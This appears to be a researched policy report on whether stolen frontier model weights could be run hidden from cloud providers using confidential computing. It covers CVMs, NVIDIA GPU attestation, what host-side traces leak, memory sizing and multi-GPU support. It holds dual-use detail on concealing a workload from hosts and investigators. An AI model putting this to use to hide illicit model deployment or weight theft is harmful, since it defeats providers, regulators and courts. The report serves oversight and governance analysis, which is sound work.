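# Confidential computing as a way for cloud renters to hide which model they run

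## What confidential computing is and why it matters for stolen models

Confidential computing lets someone run software on another party's computer without that party being able to read the software or its data while it runs. The processor enforces this protection, so it does not depend on a promise by the computer's owner. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer some form of it in their clouds. AI companies have adopted it to keep their customers' data hidden from cloud companies and to prevent anyone from copying their models.

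The same protection might also help someone who has stolen a model. Suppose a state steals a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, but has too few suitable chips at home, perhaps because of export controls. It could rent machines from a cloud company abroad and turn on the feature that stops the company from looking inside them. How well this would work, and how a provider, regulator or court might lawfully find out, depends on technical details.

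### Weights, tenants and hosts

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does well on its training data. For a frontier model, this occupies a very large number of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the use of the trained model. The user's text is converted to numbers, which the chips multiply through the weights to produce an answer. Someone who steals the weights and knows the model's architecture (the order and layout of the calculations) can skip the training. The weights are worth stealing because serving a modest number of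 users takes a small fraction of the hardware that training took.

Many organizations that run large models rent the machines from a cloud provider. The customer is the tenant, and the provider's side is the host, which here includes the provider's staff, its operating system, the physical hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. On an ordinary rented machine, the hypervisor can access everything in the tenant's memory. Providers promise in their contracts not to look, and they have commercial reasons to keep that promise, but nothing in the machine prevents them from looking.

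Tenants have long been able to encrypt files on a disk (data at rest) and traffic on a network (data in transit). Data in use is harder to encrypt because a processor has to work on the actual numbers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that inference needs full access to the inputs, outputs and weights. In their judgment, homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on data without decrypting it, is not yet mature enough for inference at this scale. The weights therefore have to be unencrypted in memory at some point, and on an ordinary machine the host could copy them.

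Confidential computing makes data readable only inside an isolated part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment (TEE). The rest of the machine, including the operating system and the hypervisor, cannot read the TEE's contents or change them undetected. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes the basic mechanism, in which an encryption engine encrypts data on its way into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The TEE also disables debugging tools, which the host could otherwise use to access those contents.

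The most important kind of TEE for AI is the confidential virtual machine (CVM). It uses Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP to put a whole virtual machine inside the protected area, so the tenant can move existing software into it with little or no rewriting. Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection is of little use unless it covers them too. NVIDIA's recent data-center GPUs therefore have a confidential mode, in which the GPU joins the CVM's protected area.

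### How a tenant checks a machine it cannot see

Confidential computing is of little use to a cloud renter who can't verify that it is in place. For example, a hospital might adapt an open model to its own patient records and want to run it in a public cloud. NVIDIA's *What Is Confidential Computing?* includes hospitals among the technology's intended customers. Both the doctors' questions and the model itself are sensitive, since the weights may retain traces of the records.

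Before renting anything, the hospital prepares the software that will run in the CVM and computes a cryptographic hash of each component, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the component does. It uploads the encrypted weights and keeps the key on its own server. When the rented CVM starts, the hardware hashes the firmware, the operating system and the programs as they load. These hashes are called measurements. The hardware lists them in an attestation, a signed report that others can check remotely, and the CVM sends it to the hospital's key server.

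The server confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the measurements with the hospital's own list. If they match, it sends the decryption key for the weights, encrypted so that only this CVM can open it. The weights first become readable at this point, inside the TEE. A cloud employee with full administrative rights would still see only encrypted memory and traffic.

The verifier is whoever checks the attestation, in this example the hospital. The host relays the messages but has no part in the check. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a variant used by services open to the public, in which the provider publishes its source code and a customer compares the attestation with the fingerprint of that code before sending a prompt.

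An attestation shows which software was loaded, but not whether that software is free of faults. Miller reports that in November 2026 an attacker exploited a flaw in the program that served the models at the inference provider NEAR AI and ran malicious code there, while the TEE around the program worked as designed. At another provider, Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

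### The three parties, and why laboratories want this

The hospital plays two roles that usually belong to different organizations in commercial AI. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties. The model owner built or adapted the model and wants to keep its weights and architecture secret. The data owner, who is the end user, wants to keep the prompts and answers secret. The service provider supplies the machines and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see the model or the data. None of the three has to trust the others to behave well, but all of them have to trust the companies that make the chips.

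The white paper's threat model assumes that an attacker controls everything outside the TEE, including the machine's operating system, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. The model owner therefore has to treat the host as a possible thief. If the TEE protects the weights under these conditions, a laboratory can place its model with a cloud company, or on a customer's own premises, without handing over a usable copy.

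Confidential computing is publicized mostly as a way to protect user data, but protecting model weights is a separate reason to use it. Irregular sees models with dangerous capabilities as the main case for this. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, ranks defenses against theft on five levels. Levels 4 and 5 are meant to withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states, and the report strongly recommends confidential computing, where it is available, for models that need those levels.

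The leading laboratories do not seem to be there yet. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026 that places both companies at or just below level 3, which is enough to protect against criminals but not against a capable state. The account is second-hand, Reuters could not verify it, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 put nation-state attackers with novel exploits outside the scope of its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer meets that bar. So it is plausible that a state could steal frontier weights.

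Some newer tools protect weights as they leave the builder's servers. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, describes one from the company OPAQUE. The weights stay encrypted until the receiving machine proves by attestation that it meets conditions the builder has signed, and the builder can withdraw access later. The procedure is the same as the hospital's, except that here the customer is the untrusted party. It protects copies that leave in encrypted form, but not readable copies taken from somewhere else. Such copies generally exist, because, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out, the finished weights sit unencrypted in the owner's storage before anyone prepares them for protected use, unless training itself happens in a TEE.

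Confidential computing is becoming common. Apple, Google and Meta already run systems of this kind, according to *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI began testing its version with a small group of business customers in November 2026. As more customers use confidential mode for legitimate reasons, a host can infer less from a tenant's request for it.

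### The same protection for a thief

A thief can prepare software, encrypt the stolen weights with a fresh key, rent a CVM, check the attestation and release the key, and each step works exactly as it did for the hospital. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use "model owner" for the organization that built or adapted the model, which is a natural assumption in a paper about protecting such organizations. But in the procedure itself, whoever holds the key acts as the owner. No step checks where the weights came from, and the processor has no information that would show whether they were stolen.

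One might hope that the attestation would at least give the model away, since it lists fingerprints of what is running. In the white paper's design it does not. The program inside the TEE is a generic loader, which receives encrypted weights as data after it has started, and the authors recommend building it so that one loader can serve many different models. A host that somehow obtained the attestation report would learn which loader was running. It would not learn whether the loader held a hospital's model or a stolen one. (A system could be built to measure the weights as well, and this possibility becomes important for oversight.)

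The white paper also advises model owners to log every use of the key that decrypts their weights, so that they can trace illicit use. This helps against someone who misuses the owner's key server, but not against a thief who has an unencrypted copy of the weights and so never contacts the server.

It would be easy to overstate what confidential computing contributes here. A thief who wants to run a stolen model abroad needs four things:

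- The weight file, together with enough knowledge of the architecture to use it. Confidential computing makes this harder to get, if the laboratory uses it well. Once a readable copy is out, it makes no difference.
- Software to serve the model. Open-source serving programs exist, though an unusual architecture may need extra work. Confidential computing hides this software from the host but doesn't supply it.
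- Enough suitable chips, well connected to each other. Confidential mode narrows the choice, because the processor and the GPU both have to support it and the provider has to offer it.
- An account with a provider, which means a name, a means of payment and a contract. All of this lies outside the TEE, and confidential computing leaves it as visible as before.

Confidential mode therefore keeps the host from looking at the second item and at the thief's working copy of the first. This may matter less than it seems for day-to-day concealment, since providers don't usually go through their tenants' memory anyway, but it matters when somebody has a reason to look. On an ordinary machine, a provider with a court order could copy the tenant's memory and have the laboratory compare it with the real weights. In confidential mode, the provider couldn't do this unless someone broke the protection.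 The same architecture that blocks an investigator also protects honest customers. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's test, describes it as replacing a promise not to look at customers' data with a system in which the company cannot see it.

The host still knows who rented the machine and for how long. It can also measure how much power the machine draws and how much data it sends, and it can shut the machine down.

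### What has happened so far

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of anyone running stolen frontier weights on rented confidential hardware, though other kinds of incidents are on record.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI warned that Chinese companies were extracting capabilities from American models. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) explains that the companies used distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. The warning concerned six firms and the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces a model that imitates the original, whose weight file stays in the laboratory.

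Criminals steal access to models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) documents a trade in stolen cloud accounts and model credentials that has left victims with six-figure bills. In a case of unauthorized access that came to light in April 2026, a few contractors at data-labeling firms obtained a key to Anthropic's API and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Nobody took weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

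The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has run a stolen model this way, and almost no evidence about whether someone could. It is plausible that nobody has yet gone to the trouble, because distillation and stolen credentials are cheaper than stealing a frontier model's weights and then finding the chips to run them. But if someone had succeeded, the host would have little to report, and a laboratory that discovered a theft might have reasons to keep quiet.

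Anyone who judges or designs oversight therefore needs to know whether a tenant could keep a frontier-size model hidden, given how much hardware it needs and how much the host can still observe from outside. They also need to know whether the system can be designed to protect an honest tenant's secrets while still letting a provider, regulator or court learn what it is entitled to know.

In the 2026 talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's private infrastructure team, argues that confidential computing can support strong safety checks without routine human access to the data. 凤凰网 notes that OpenAI's business offering already includes automated safety review of content that its staff do not see. But OpenAI controls the safety software there. On a rented machine, the tenant decides what runs inside the TEE, and a tenant who has stolen a model has no reason to install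 a safety check.

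## What the hardware hides from the cloud provider

Whether a host could recognize a stolen model depends first on which parts of the machine the host can still read. The hospital's model is again a useful example, because a thief's model would take the same route. If it has 70 billion weights at one byte each, the file is 70 gigabytes, which leaves a little room for working data on an NVIDIA H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. The H100, part of NVIDIA's Hopper generation, was the first GPU with a confidential mode.

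### Starting the virtual machine

A GPU in confidential mode works only with a confidential virtual machine (CVM), which the host builds first. The host loads the initial files into memory, usually firmware, an operating system kernel and a small file system, and then has the processor turn them into a protected machine. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that on AMD chips, a separate security processor generates an encryption key for each such virtual machine and places it in the memory controller, which does the encrypting. The hypervisor never holds the key. Whenever the virtual machine pauses, the hardware also encrypts the values the processor was working on. A table recording the owner of each memory page stops the hypervisor from secretly swapping pages or restoring old contents.

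Intel's TDX achieves a similar result with different components. *Intel TDX Demystified* (Cheng, Ozga and colleagues, 2023) describes an Intel-signed software module that does the sensitive work of managing CVMs in place of the hypervisor.

The hypervisor still has considerable control over the CVM. It assigns the CVM's physical memory and controls when it runs and which devices it can use. It can also pause or end the CVM at any time, and neither design tries to prevent this. The hypervisor can observe when and why the CVM returns control to it. By monitoring the page tables, it can also tell which pages the CVM touches, though not what they contain. On older AMD chips, it could also observe changes in the encrypted contents, which researchers used to develop practical attacks. Current chips can hide the encrypted contents too.

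Everything that enters or leaves the CVM passes through memory that the host can read. Cheng and colleagues point out that TDX doesn't protect these shared areas, so the tenant has to encrypt whatever it puts there. It can do this with ordinary tools, using TLS (the encryption that secures websites) for network traffic and disk encryption for files. The hospital's weights are therefore encrypted on the host's network and disks, though the host can see that they take up 70 gigabytes.

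### Bringing in the GPU

The host also has to switch on the GPU's confidential mode. According to NVIDIA, the host does this on the H100 by requesting the mode and then resetting the GPU. A provider therefore always knows which of its GPUs are in confidential mode, and it can decline to offer the mode. After the reset, the GPU's firmware wipes the GPU's memory and sets up a firewall before it opens PCIe, the connection between the GPU and the rest of the computer.

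NVIDIA has published no full specification of what happens inside the GPU during this time. Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University pieced it together in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2026) from the open parts of NVIDIA's driver, its patents, forum posts by its engineers and their own experiments. Besides the units that do the arithmetic, the GPU contains several small control processors, which start one after another. Permanent code in the chip checks NVIDIA's signature on the first processor's firmware. That processor then checks the firmware of the next, the GPU System Processor, which manages the GPU and exchanges commands with the driver. Firmware that the host has tampered with fails the signature check and does not run.

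The driver, the software that operates the GPU, runs inside the CVM. It carries out a Diffie-Hellman exchange with the GPU System Processor, which lets the two agree on a secret number even if others can read their messages. The host relays these messages but cannot work out the secret. Both sides then use this master secret to derive separate session keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues list 44 keys for the H100: six for traffic with the GPU System Processor, six for a second security processor, and 32 for the eight copy engines that move data in bulk.

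Host software normally reaches a GPU through two windows, one onto its control registers (small storage cells that hold its settings and status) and one onto its memory. In confidential mode, the firewall hides nearly all of the registers and blocks access to a protected region that takes up most of the memory. The units that do the arithmetic can only work inside this region, so a program running on them cannot write weights where the host could read them.

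The firewall has to be reliable, because the GPU's memory is not encrypted. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models against theft, explains that only access control protects the weights stored there. The GPU reads the weights at very high speed during each step of the calculation, and encryption would slow down every read. NVIDIA considers the memory safe from everyday physical attack tools because it is in the same package as the GPU chip.

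### From encrypted file to answer

Once the hospital's key server is satisfied with the attestation, it sends the key for the weights to the CVM. The weights then reach the GPU in these steps:

1. The CVM reads a piece of the encrypted file and decrypts it in its private memory with the hospital's key.
2. The driver software encrypts the piece again, this time with a session key, and copies it into a staging buffer. This is a stretch of ordinary memory that both the host and the GPU can read. NVIDIA calls it a bounce buffer.
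3. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the piece, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region.
4. The CVM and the GPU repeat this until all 70 gigabytes are in place.

The weights are readable in the CVM's private memory and in the GPU's protected region, and the host can access neither. A counter that changes with every message makes identical data look different each time, and makes the check fail if someone records a message and resends it.

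Outsiders know less about this route than about the rest of the system, although it matters most for the weights. The NVIDIA software that moves them is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see it collecting the keys for the copy engines and calling encryption functions, but they describe much of the rest as reasoned speculation. A later test supports their account. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) attached a probe to the decryption function while a newer GPU, the B200, sent 8.25 GiB of data back to the CVM. The probe caught 17,505 calls handling a total of 8.44 GiB, so all or very nearly all of the data must have crossed in encrypted form.

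The double handling slows the transfer. NVIDIA measured about 4 gigabytes per second between processor and GPU on early H100 systems, and Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 on the B200, where a single processor core does the encryption for each GPU. Loading the hospital's file would take roughly 18 seconds at the first speed and 7 at the second, after which the weights stay on the GPU.

When a doctor sends the model a question, the host forwards every packet but cannot read any of them. The question arrives over an encrypted connection that ends inside the CVM. The CVM turns the text into numbers, encrypts them with a session key and passes them to the GPU. NVIDIA's software also encrypts and signs the commands and program code for the GPU before they cross the link. The GPU decrypts the numbers and calculates with them at its normal speed. After each step, it sends the next piece of the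 answer back to the CVM in a small encrypted message, and the CVM sends the text to the doctor over the original connection.

When the hospital ends the session, the host resets the GPU and the firmware wipes its memory again. NVIDIA's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the session keys exist only for the session and are destroyed when the virtual machine is torn down or the GPU is reset. A provider can cut a tenant's power or network at any time, and the white paper says the protection does not cover such interruptions. But a provider that stops a suspicious workload this way also destroys the only readable copy of the model on its premises, which makes the workload harder to investigate. An encrypted file may remain on the provider's disks, but opening it would require the tenant's key.

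### What Blackwell changes

NVIDIA designed Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, to work without the staging buffer by using two industry standards. TDISP sets out how a CVM checks a device and admits it to the protected area. Once admitted, the GPU can read and write the CVM's private memory directly. IDE encrypts the PCIe link, with hardware at both ends doing the work that software does on Hopper. Removing the buffer saves time, and it would also stop the host's software from watching encrypted pieces of data come and go in shared memory that it can read.

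Direct access has been slow to arrive. The white paper lists it as an alternative that needs a compatible processor, a Blackwell GPU and supporting firmware and drivers, and any switch in between must also support it. Gu and colleagues cite the release notes for version 590 of NVIDIA's driver as showing that both generations still used only staging buffers. Asad and Grunseid tested a later version, 595, in mid-2026 and found that their B200 system still used the staging buffer. They wrote that the necessary hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for it. Linux support is also arriving in stages. *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026), a set of proposed changes to support the feature on AMD machines, lists four phases, from encrypting the link to attesting the device. A provider's Blackwell machine may therefore not use the inline encryption shown in diagrams of Blackwell, so anyone assessing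 a particular cloud needs to know which method it uses.

A second change has already reached customers. Models too large for one GPU run on several, which pass intermediate results to each other over a fast connection called NVLink. Hopper's mode for this, Protected PCIe, gives a single CVM all eight GPUs of a server and the four switches that connect them. NVIDIA left NVLink traffic unencrypted in this mode to improve performance. Gu and colleagues note that anyone able to intercept traffic at the switches or along the links might read or tamper with it.

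Blackwell has hardware to encrypt the NVLink connections between GPUs. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user confirmed having this encryption working on servers with eight B200s under the 590 driver. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the same protection for a whole rack of its newer Rubin GPUs. A host can therefore learn less from the connections between GPUs on a Blackwell server than on a Hopper one, although the route from the CVM to the GPU has changed little so far.

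### How the tenant checks the GPU

Encryption is worth little if the tenant doesn't know who is at the other end. A dishonest host could connect the CVM to a program that imitates a GPU, complete the key exchange and collect the weights. Attestation is meant to rule this out. On an H100, Gu and colleagues found, it works as follows:

1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a private key into the chip. Every GPU has a different one, and no software can read it. NVIDIA certifies the matching public key.
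2. Each time the GPU starts, it combines its burned-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. The first key signs a certificate for the second.
3. The verifier collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The chain runs from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier throws away the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy, because a manipulated driver could supply a false one.
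4. The verifier asks an online service run by NVIDIA whether any of the certificates has been revoked. (NVIDIA's power to revoke certificates is also a possible policy tool.)
5. The GPU produces its report, which holds 64 records and carries the attestation key's signature. Each record contains the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting.
6. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report, downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for them, and compares the hashes. A single mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
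7. If everything matches, the tenant can set the GPU to "ready". Until then it will not run the tenant's programs.

The processor produces its own report about the CVM. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes a remote service, run by the company, that checks both reports together. The check usually happens once, at startup, and adds no delay to later requests.

The tenant checks the attestation evidence, either with software inside the CVM or by sending it to a service it trusts. Nertney and Mandakolathur advise the host to attest its hardware too, before it sets up the CVM. This assures the host that its GPU is genuine and runs proper firmware, but the tenant's model isn't on the machine yet. Once the tenant has taken over, the procedure doesn't require it to share any result with the host. NVIDIA may learn a little more, since the revocation queries concern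 the certificates of individual GPUs. An online check would let the company see that someone is attesting a particular chip, but not for what purpose.

Even with full access to the GPU's report, the host would learn little about which model the tenant runs. The report identifies the GPU, its firmware and configuration, and its driver version. It contains no hash of the tenant's programs and none of the model's weights. Two H100s with the same firmware, driver and settings would match the same reference values, whatever models they held.

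### When a measurement covers the weights

The processor's report on the CVM comes closer to the model, because it measures software that the tenant has chosen. Asad and colleagues explain how AMD's version builds this measurement. As the host loads each page of the initial memory, the security processor computes

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, hash of the page, address, page type, permissions)

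The measurement in the report is the last in a chain of digests computed with SHA-384, a standard hash function. Each digest depends on the one before it, so loading the same pages in a different order changes the measurement.

Whether the measurement covers the weights depends on when they are loaded. In a typical setup, it covers the firmware, the kernel, the initial file system, the kernel's command line (a short text of startup settings) and the processor's starting state. It does not cover disks that the CVM opens later, files that it downloads or anything that changes while it runs. The hospital's CVM loads the weights from a disk after startup, so the measurement would be the same if it loaded any other model.

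A tenant could instead put the weights into the initial file system, where the measurement would include them. This would be clumsy with 70 gigabytes of weights, and the host could read them because it loads the initial file system itself. Encrypting the weights beforehand would prevent the host from reading them, but the measurement would then cover only the encrypted version, which changes with the key and doesn't identify a particular model.

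A neater solution is to put a hash of the unencrypted weights on the kernel's command line and use a startup program that loads only weights that match it. The measurement then covers the weights indirectly. The host supplies the command line at launch, so it would also see the hash.

The third possibility is a 64-byte field in the report that the CVM can fill with any data. A program in the CVM could decrypt the weights, hash them and put the hash in this field for the processor to sign. Services already use the field to tie a network connection to the attested machine. The CVM puts a hash of the connection's public key in the report, and the user's software checks that it matches the key the connection uses. The CVM can commit to several things at once by listing them in a document and putting the document's hash in the field.

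The processor's signature shows that the CVM submitted the 64 bytes in this field, but not that they are the hash of the weights in use. To trust the hash, a verifier would have to recognize the program that filled the field from its measurement and know that it hashes the weights it actually uses. On an ordinary rented machine the tenant chooses the program, so the tenant decides whether any report contains reliable information about the model. The host cannot add that information afterwards.

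### What an H100 still reveals

Gu and colleagues also tested how much information leaks despite the protection. They used a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, assigned one GPU to a CVM, and examined what software on the host could observe. Unlike a real host, they also controlled the CVM, so they could compare what leaked with what the driver was doing.

The first test covered the control registers. A program read the whole 16-megabyte window four bytes at a time, which takes about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads (roughly 333,000) returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error. With the mode on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042, or 0.02%, still returned a readable value. An observer cannot tell whether a zero means that a register is hidden or that it doesn't exist.

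The remaining fields are harder to judge. The host needs a few registers to manage the card, but NVIDIA has not fully documented what they contain, and the researchers asked it to do so. They did not show that any of the 1,042 fields reveals anything about a tenant's work, but they could not rule it out.

The driver sends commands to the GPU System Processor through a queue in shared memory. The researchers identified 1,588 types of command from NVIDIA's development software, then copied the shared memory from the hypervisor's side. The commands and their parameters were encrypted, but the queue's bookkeeping was in plain text, including the positions of the next entries to read and write, sequence numbers and the number of elements in each command. A host can use this to see when the driver sends commands and, for commands that take up more than one element, can often infer the type. It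 might also make the GPU skip or repeat a command by changing the positions, although it could not forge one.

Over the life of one CVM, the researchers recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, while size made little difference within the smaller range. An observer who could time these transfers could therefore tell large ones from small ones, but 4,096 bytes would hold only about 4,000 of the hospital's 70 billion weights. These transfers are part of the driver's own housekeeping, and the weights travel separately through the copy engines, so the experiment doesn't show whether timing could reveal the size of a model.

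Another finding may be more useful to a host, though the study did not explore that use. When the driver releases GPU memory, it orders a security processor to overwrite it, in chunks if the area is large. The driver signs these orders but does not encrypt them, so the host can watch the wiping. If each order shows how much memory it covers, a host could perhaps add up the amounts to estimate how much the tenant had been using. This would only roughly indicate the model's size, since working data takes up memory too.

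NVIDIA has closed several other ways of observing the GPU. Many servers have a separate management controller that lets technicians inspect the hardware without going through the operating system. Nertney and Mandakolathur say that in confidential mode this controller gets only general information about the card's health. The GPU also switches off its performance counters, which record in detail how a program uses the chip and could reveal what the program is doing. Asad and Grunseid found the same restriction on the B200, where NVIDIA's profiling tool stopped tracing GPU activity even though they were the tenants.

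The leaks let a curious host tell when the driver is active, when it releases memory and sometimes what kind of command it has sent. Gu and colleagues conclude that a host can infer something about the computation from these traces. They recovered no weights, prompts or program code this way, and they did not try to recognize a model. Their results come from a single H100 with drivers that NVIDIA has since replaced, so some of the details may have changed. They reported all of their findings to NVIDIA.

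### What the host sees with the mode off and on

A host learns much of what it knows about a tenant from running its business, without any leaks. For example, confidential mode doesn't disguise the power draw. Asad and Grunseid found that it did not increase consumption, and sometimes lowered it because the GPU spent more time waiting. Experiments are needed to determine how far power and traffic could narrow down what is running.

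The table shows what a host could find out if it tried, assuming that the protection works as designed. It compares an ordinary rented machine to a CVM and a GPU in confidential mode.

| | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Can copy them from memory | Sees only encrypted data; can see the size of a file on its own disks |
| Prompts and answers | Can read them in memory, even if they arrive over an encrypted connection | Sees only encrypted traffic |
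| Code | Can read all of it | Can read the startup files it loads itself, but not programs that arrive later in encrypted form |
| Memory size | Knows how much it assigned and can inspect how much is in use | Knows how much it assigned; cannot look inside, though some activity leaks |
| GPU count | Known | Known |
| Traffic volume | Can measure it | Can measure it |
| Power | Can measure it | Can measure it |
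| Customer identity | Knows the account, payment and contract details | Knows the same details |

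## Whether a frontier-size model can be served in confidential mode

A frontier model is too large for the single GPU that holds the hospital's 70-gigabyte model, so a thief who wanted to run one hidden from the host would need several GPUs working together inside one protected area. Confidential mode would have to support this without becoming too slow, and some provider would have to rent out such machines.

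### How much memory a large model needs

Companies rarely publish the sizes of their frontier models. The calculation here assumes one trillion weights, which is within the range Pattern Labs and Anthropic give for the largest models.

At 8 bits, or one byte, per weight, the file takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The H200, a later Hopper GPU with more memory than the H100, holds 141 gigabytes. A standard server has eight H200s, for a total of 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes, so the weights fit with 128 gigabytes to spare.

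The spare memory is needed for the conversations themselves. For each token (a word or part of a word) that a model reads or writes, it stores intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every later token. In a common design, the amount is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The heads are parallel units within a layer, and the 2 stands for two sets of stored results, called keys and values. With 100 layers, 8 heads, 128 numbers per head and one byte per number (plausible but invented values), each token takes 204,800 bytes, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, would need about 20 gigabytes. Six such conversations, or about 60 of 10,000 tokens each, would nearly fill the spare memory. Some newer designs store much less.

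The table shows how many GPUs the assumed model needs at different precisions, first for the weights alone and then with 200 gigabytes added for about ten of the long conversations. The B300 is a recent Blackwell GPU with 288 gigabytes of memory.

| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H200s, weights only | H200s, with conversations | B300s, weights only | B300s, with conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
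| 4 | 500 GB | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 1,000 GB | 8 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| 16 | 2,000 GB | 15 | 16 | 7 | 8 |

Rounding the weights to fewer bits can make a model's answers worse, but many operators accept 8 bits. At that precision, the model and ten long conversations need slightly more memory than one server of H200s has, but they fit easily on a server of B300s. The 16-bit version would barely fit on eight B300s, because programs cannot use quite all of the nominal memory.

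Whether a frontier model fits on one server depends heavily on its assumed size. A model with three trillion weights would need 3,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each, more than the 2,304 gigabytes in a server of B300s. Even so, an overseer should expect hidden inference to need one or a few servers, as many as many ordinary business customers rent.

### How many GPUs can share one protected area

Sources disagree about whether confidential mode can work across multiple GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which assesses 20 technical mechanisms for overseeing AI hardware, states that confidential computing on GPUs does not yet support workloads that span several GPUs. If that were right, nobody could run the assumed model in confidential mode.

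The statement was already out of date when Ansari's paper appeared in April 2026, because NVIDIA had announced the general availability of Protected PCIe, Hopper's eight-GPU mode, in April 2025. Ansari took the statement from an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues.

The mistake is understandable because NVIDIA added multi-GPU support to different products at different times. In the release notes for its August 2025 driver, NVIDIA (2025) listed the eight-GPU mode for Hopper but allowed a Blackwell CVM only one GPU, a limit it described as temporary. The white paper by Nertney and Mandakolathur, updated the same month, already described a Blackwell mode for up to eight. NVIDIA's software for running confidential workloads in containers, a common way of packaging cloud programs, also supported only one GPU at first, according to the early-access version of NVIDIA's *Platform Support*. NVIDIA's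 *Release Notes* for version 1.0.0, the first general release, list multi-GPU support for the H100, H200 and B200, and those for version 1.1.0 add the B300.

| Generation | GPUs in one protected area | Traffic between the GPUs | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One, or all eight in a server | Unencrypted | Eight-GPU mode generally available since April 2025 |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | One, or all eight in a server | Encrypted | Eight-GPU mode on NVIDIA's supported list in 2026 |
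| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Up to 72 in a rack | Encrypted | Advertised by NVIDIA, but not on the container software's list as of version 1.1.0 |

Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, would raise the limit from a server to a whole rack. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as the first rack-scale system to extend confidential computing across processors, GPUs and the NVLink connections between them. The rack contains 36 processors and 72 GPUs. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 20,700 gigabytes, ten times what the 16-bit version of the assumed model requires.

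Some vendors also advertise this for the previous generation. Supermicro's *Secure AI* promotes confidential computing on the GB300 NVL72, a rack of Blackwell GPUs. NVIDIA's supported list doesn't include that rack, and it names only AMD and Intel processors, whereas the rack uses NVIDIA's own Grace processor. An overseer should treat the rack's support for confidential computing as unconfirmed until NVIDIA lists it.

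Inference could still be spread across more than eight GPUs, because two CVMs can exchange data over an ordinary encrypted network connection. If one server runs the first half of a model's layers and the other runs the second half, only tens of kilobytes per token have to pass between them. This would be slower than using a single server and take more work to set up, but nothing in NVIDIA's documents rules it out.

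The rules for assigning GPUs affect what the provider notices. According to NVIDIA, a provider must put all of a server's GPUs into confidential mode or none, and a CVM that uses more than one GPU must take all of them. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says that confidential mode does not support MIG or vGPU, two ways of dividing a GPU among customers. A tenant can therefore rent one confidential GPU or a full server, but not the five H200s that the 4-bit version would need. Someone running a frontier-size model must request whole confidential servers, while many customers with smaller models need only one GPU.

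### How much speed confidential mode costs

Confidential mode slows the link between the CVM and the GPU, not the GPU's arithmetic. Workloads differ greatly in how they use this link, and published performance losses range from 1% to well over a third.

Loading a model sends the most data to the GPU. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) measured how much confidential mode slows this down, in a setup that makes the effect large. A virtual machine with one H100 served three models of 7 to 8 billion weights but was allowed to keep only one loaded at a time, so it swapped them in and out during each 20-minute run. The three models total about 60 gigabytes and would have fit together in the GPU's 80, so the swapping was deliberate.

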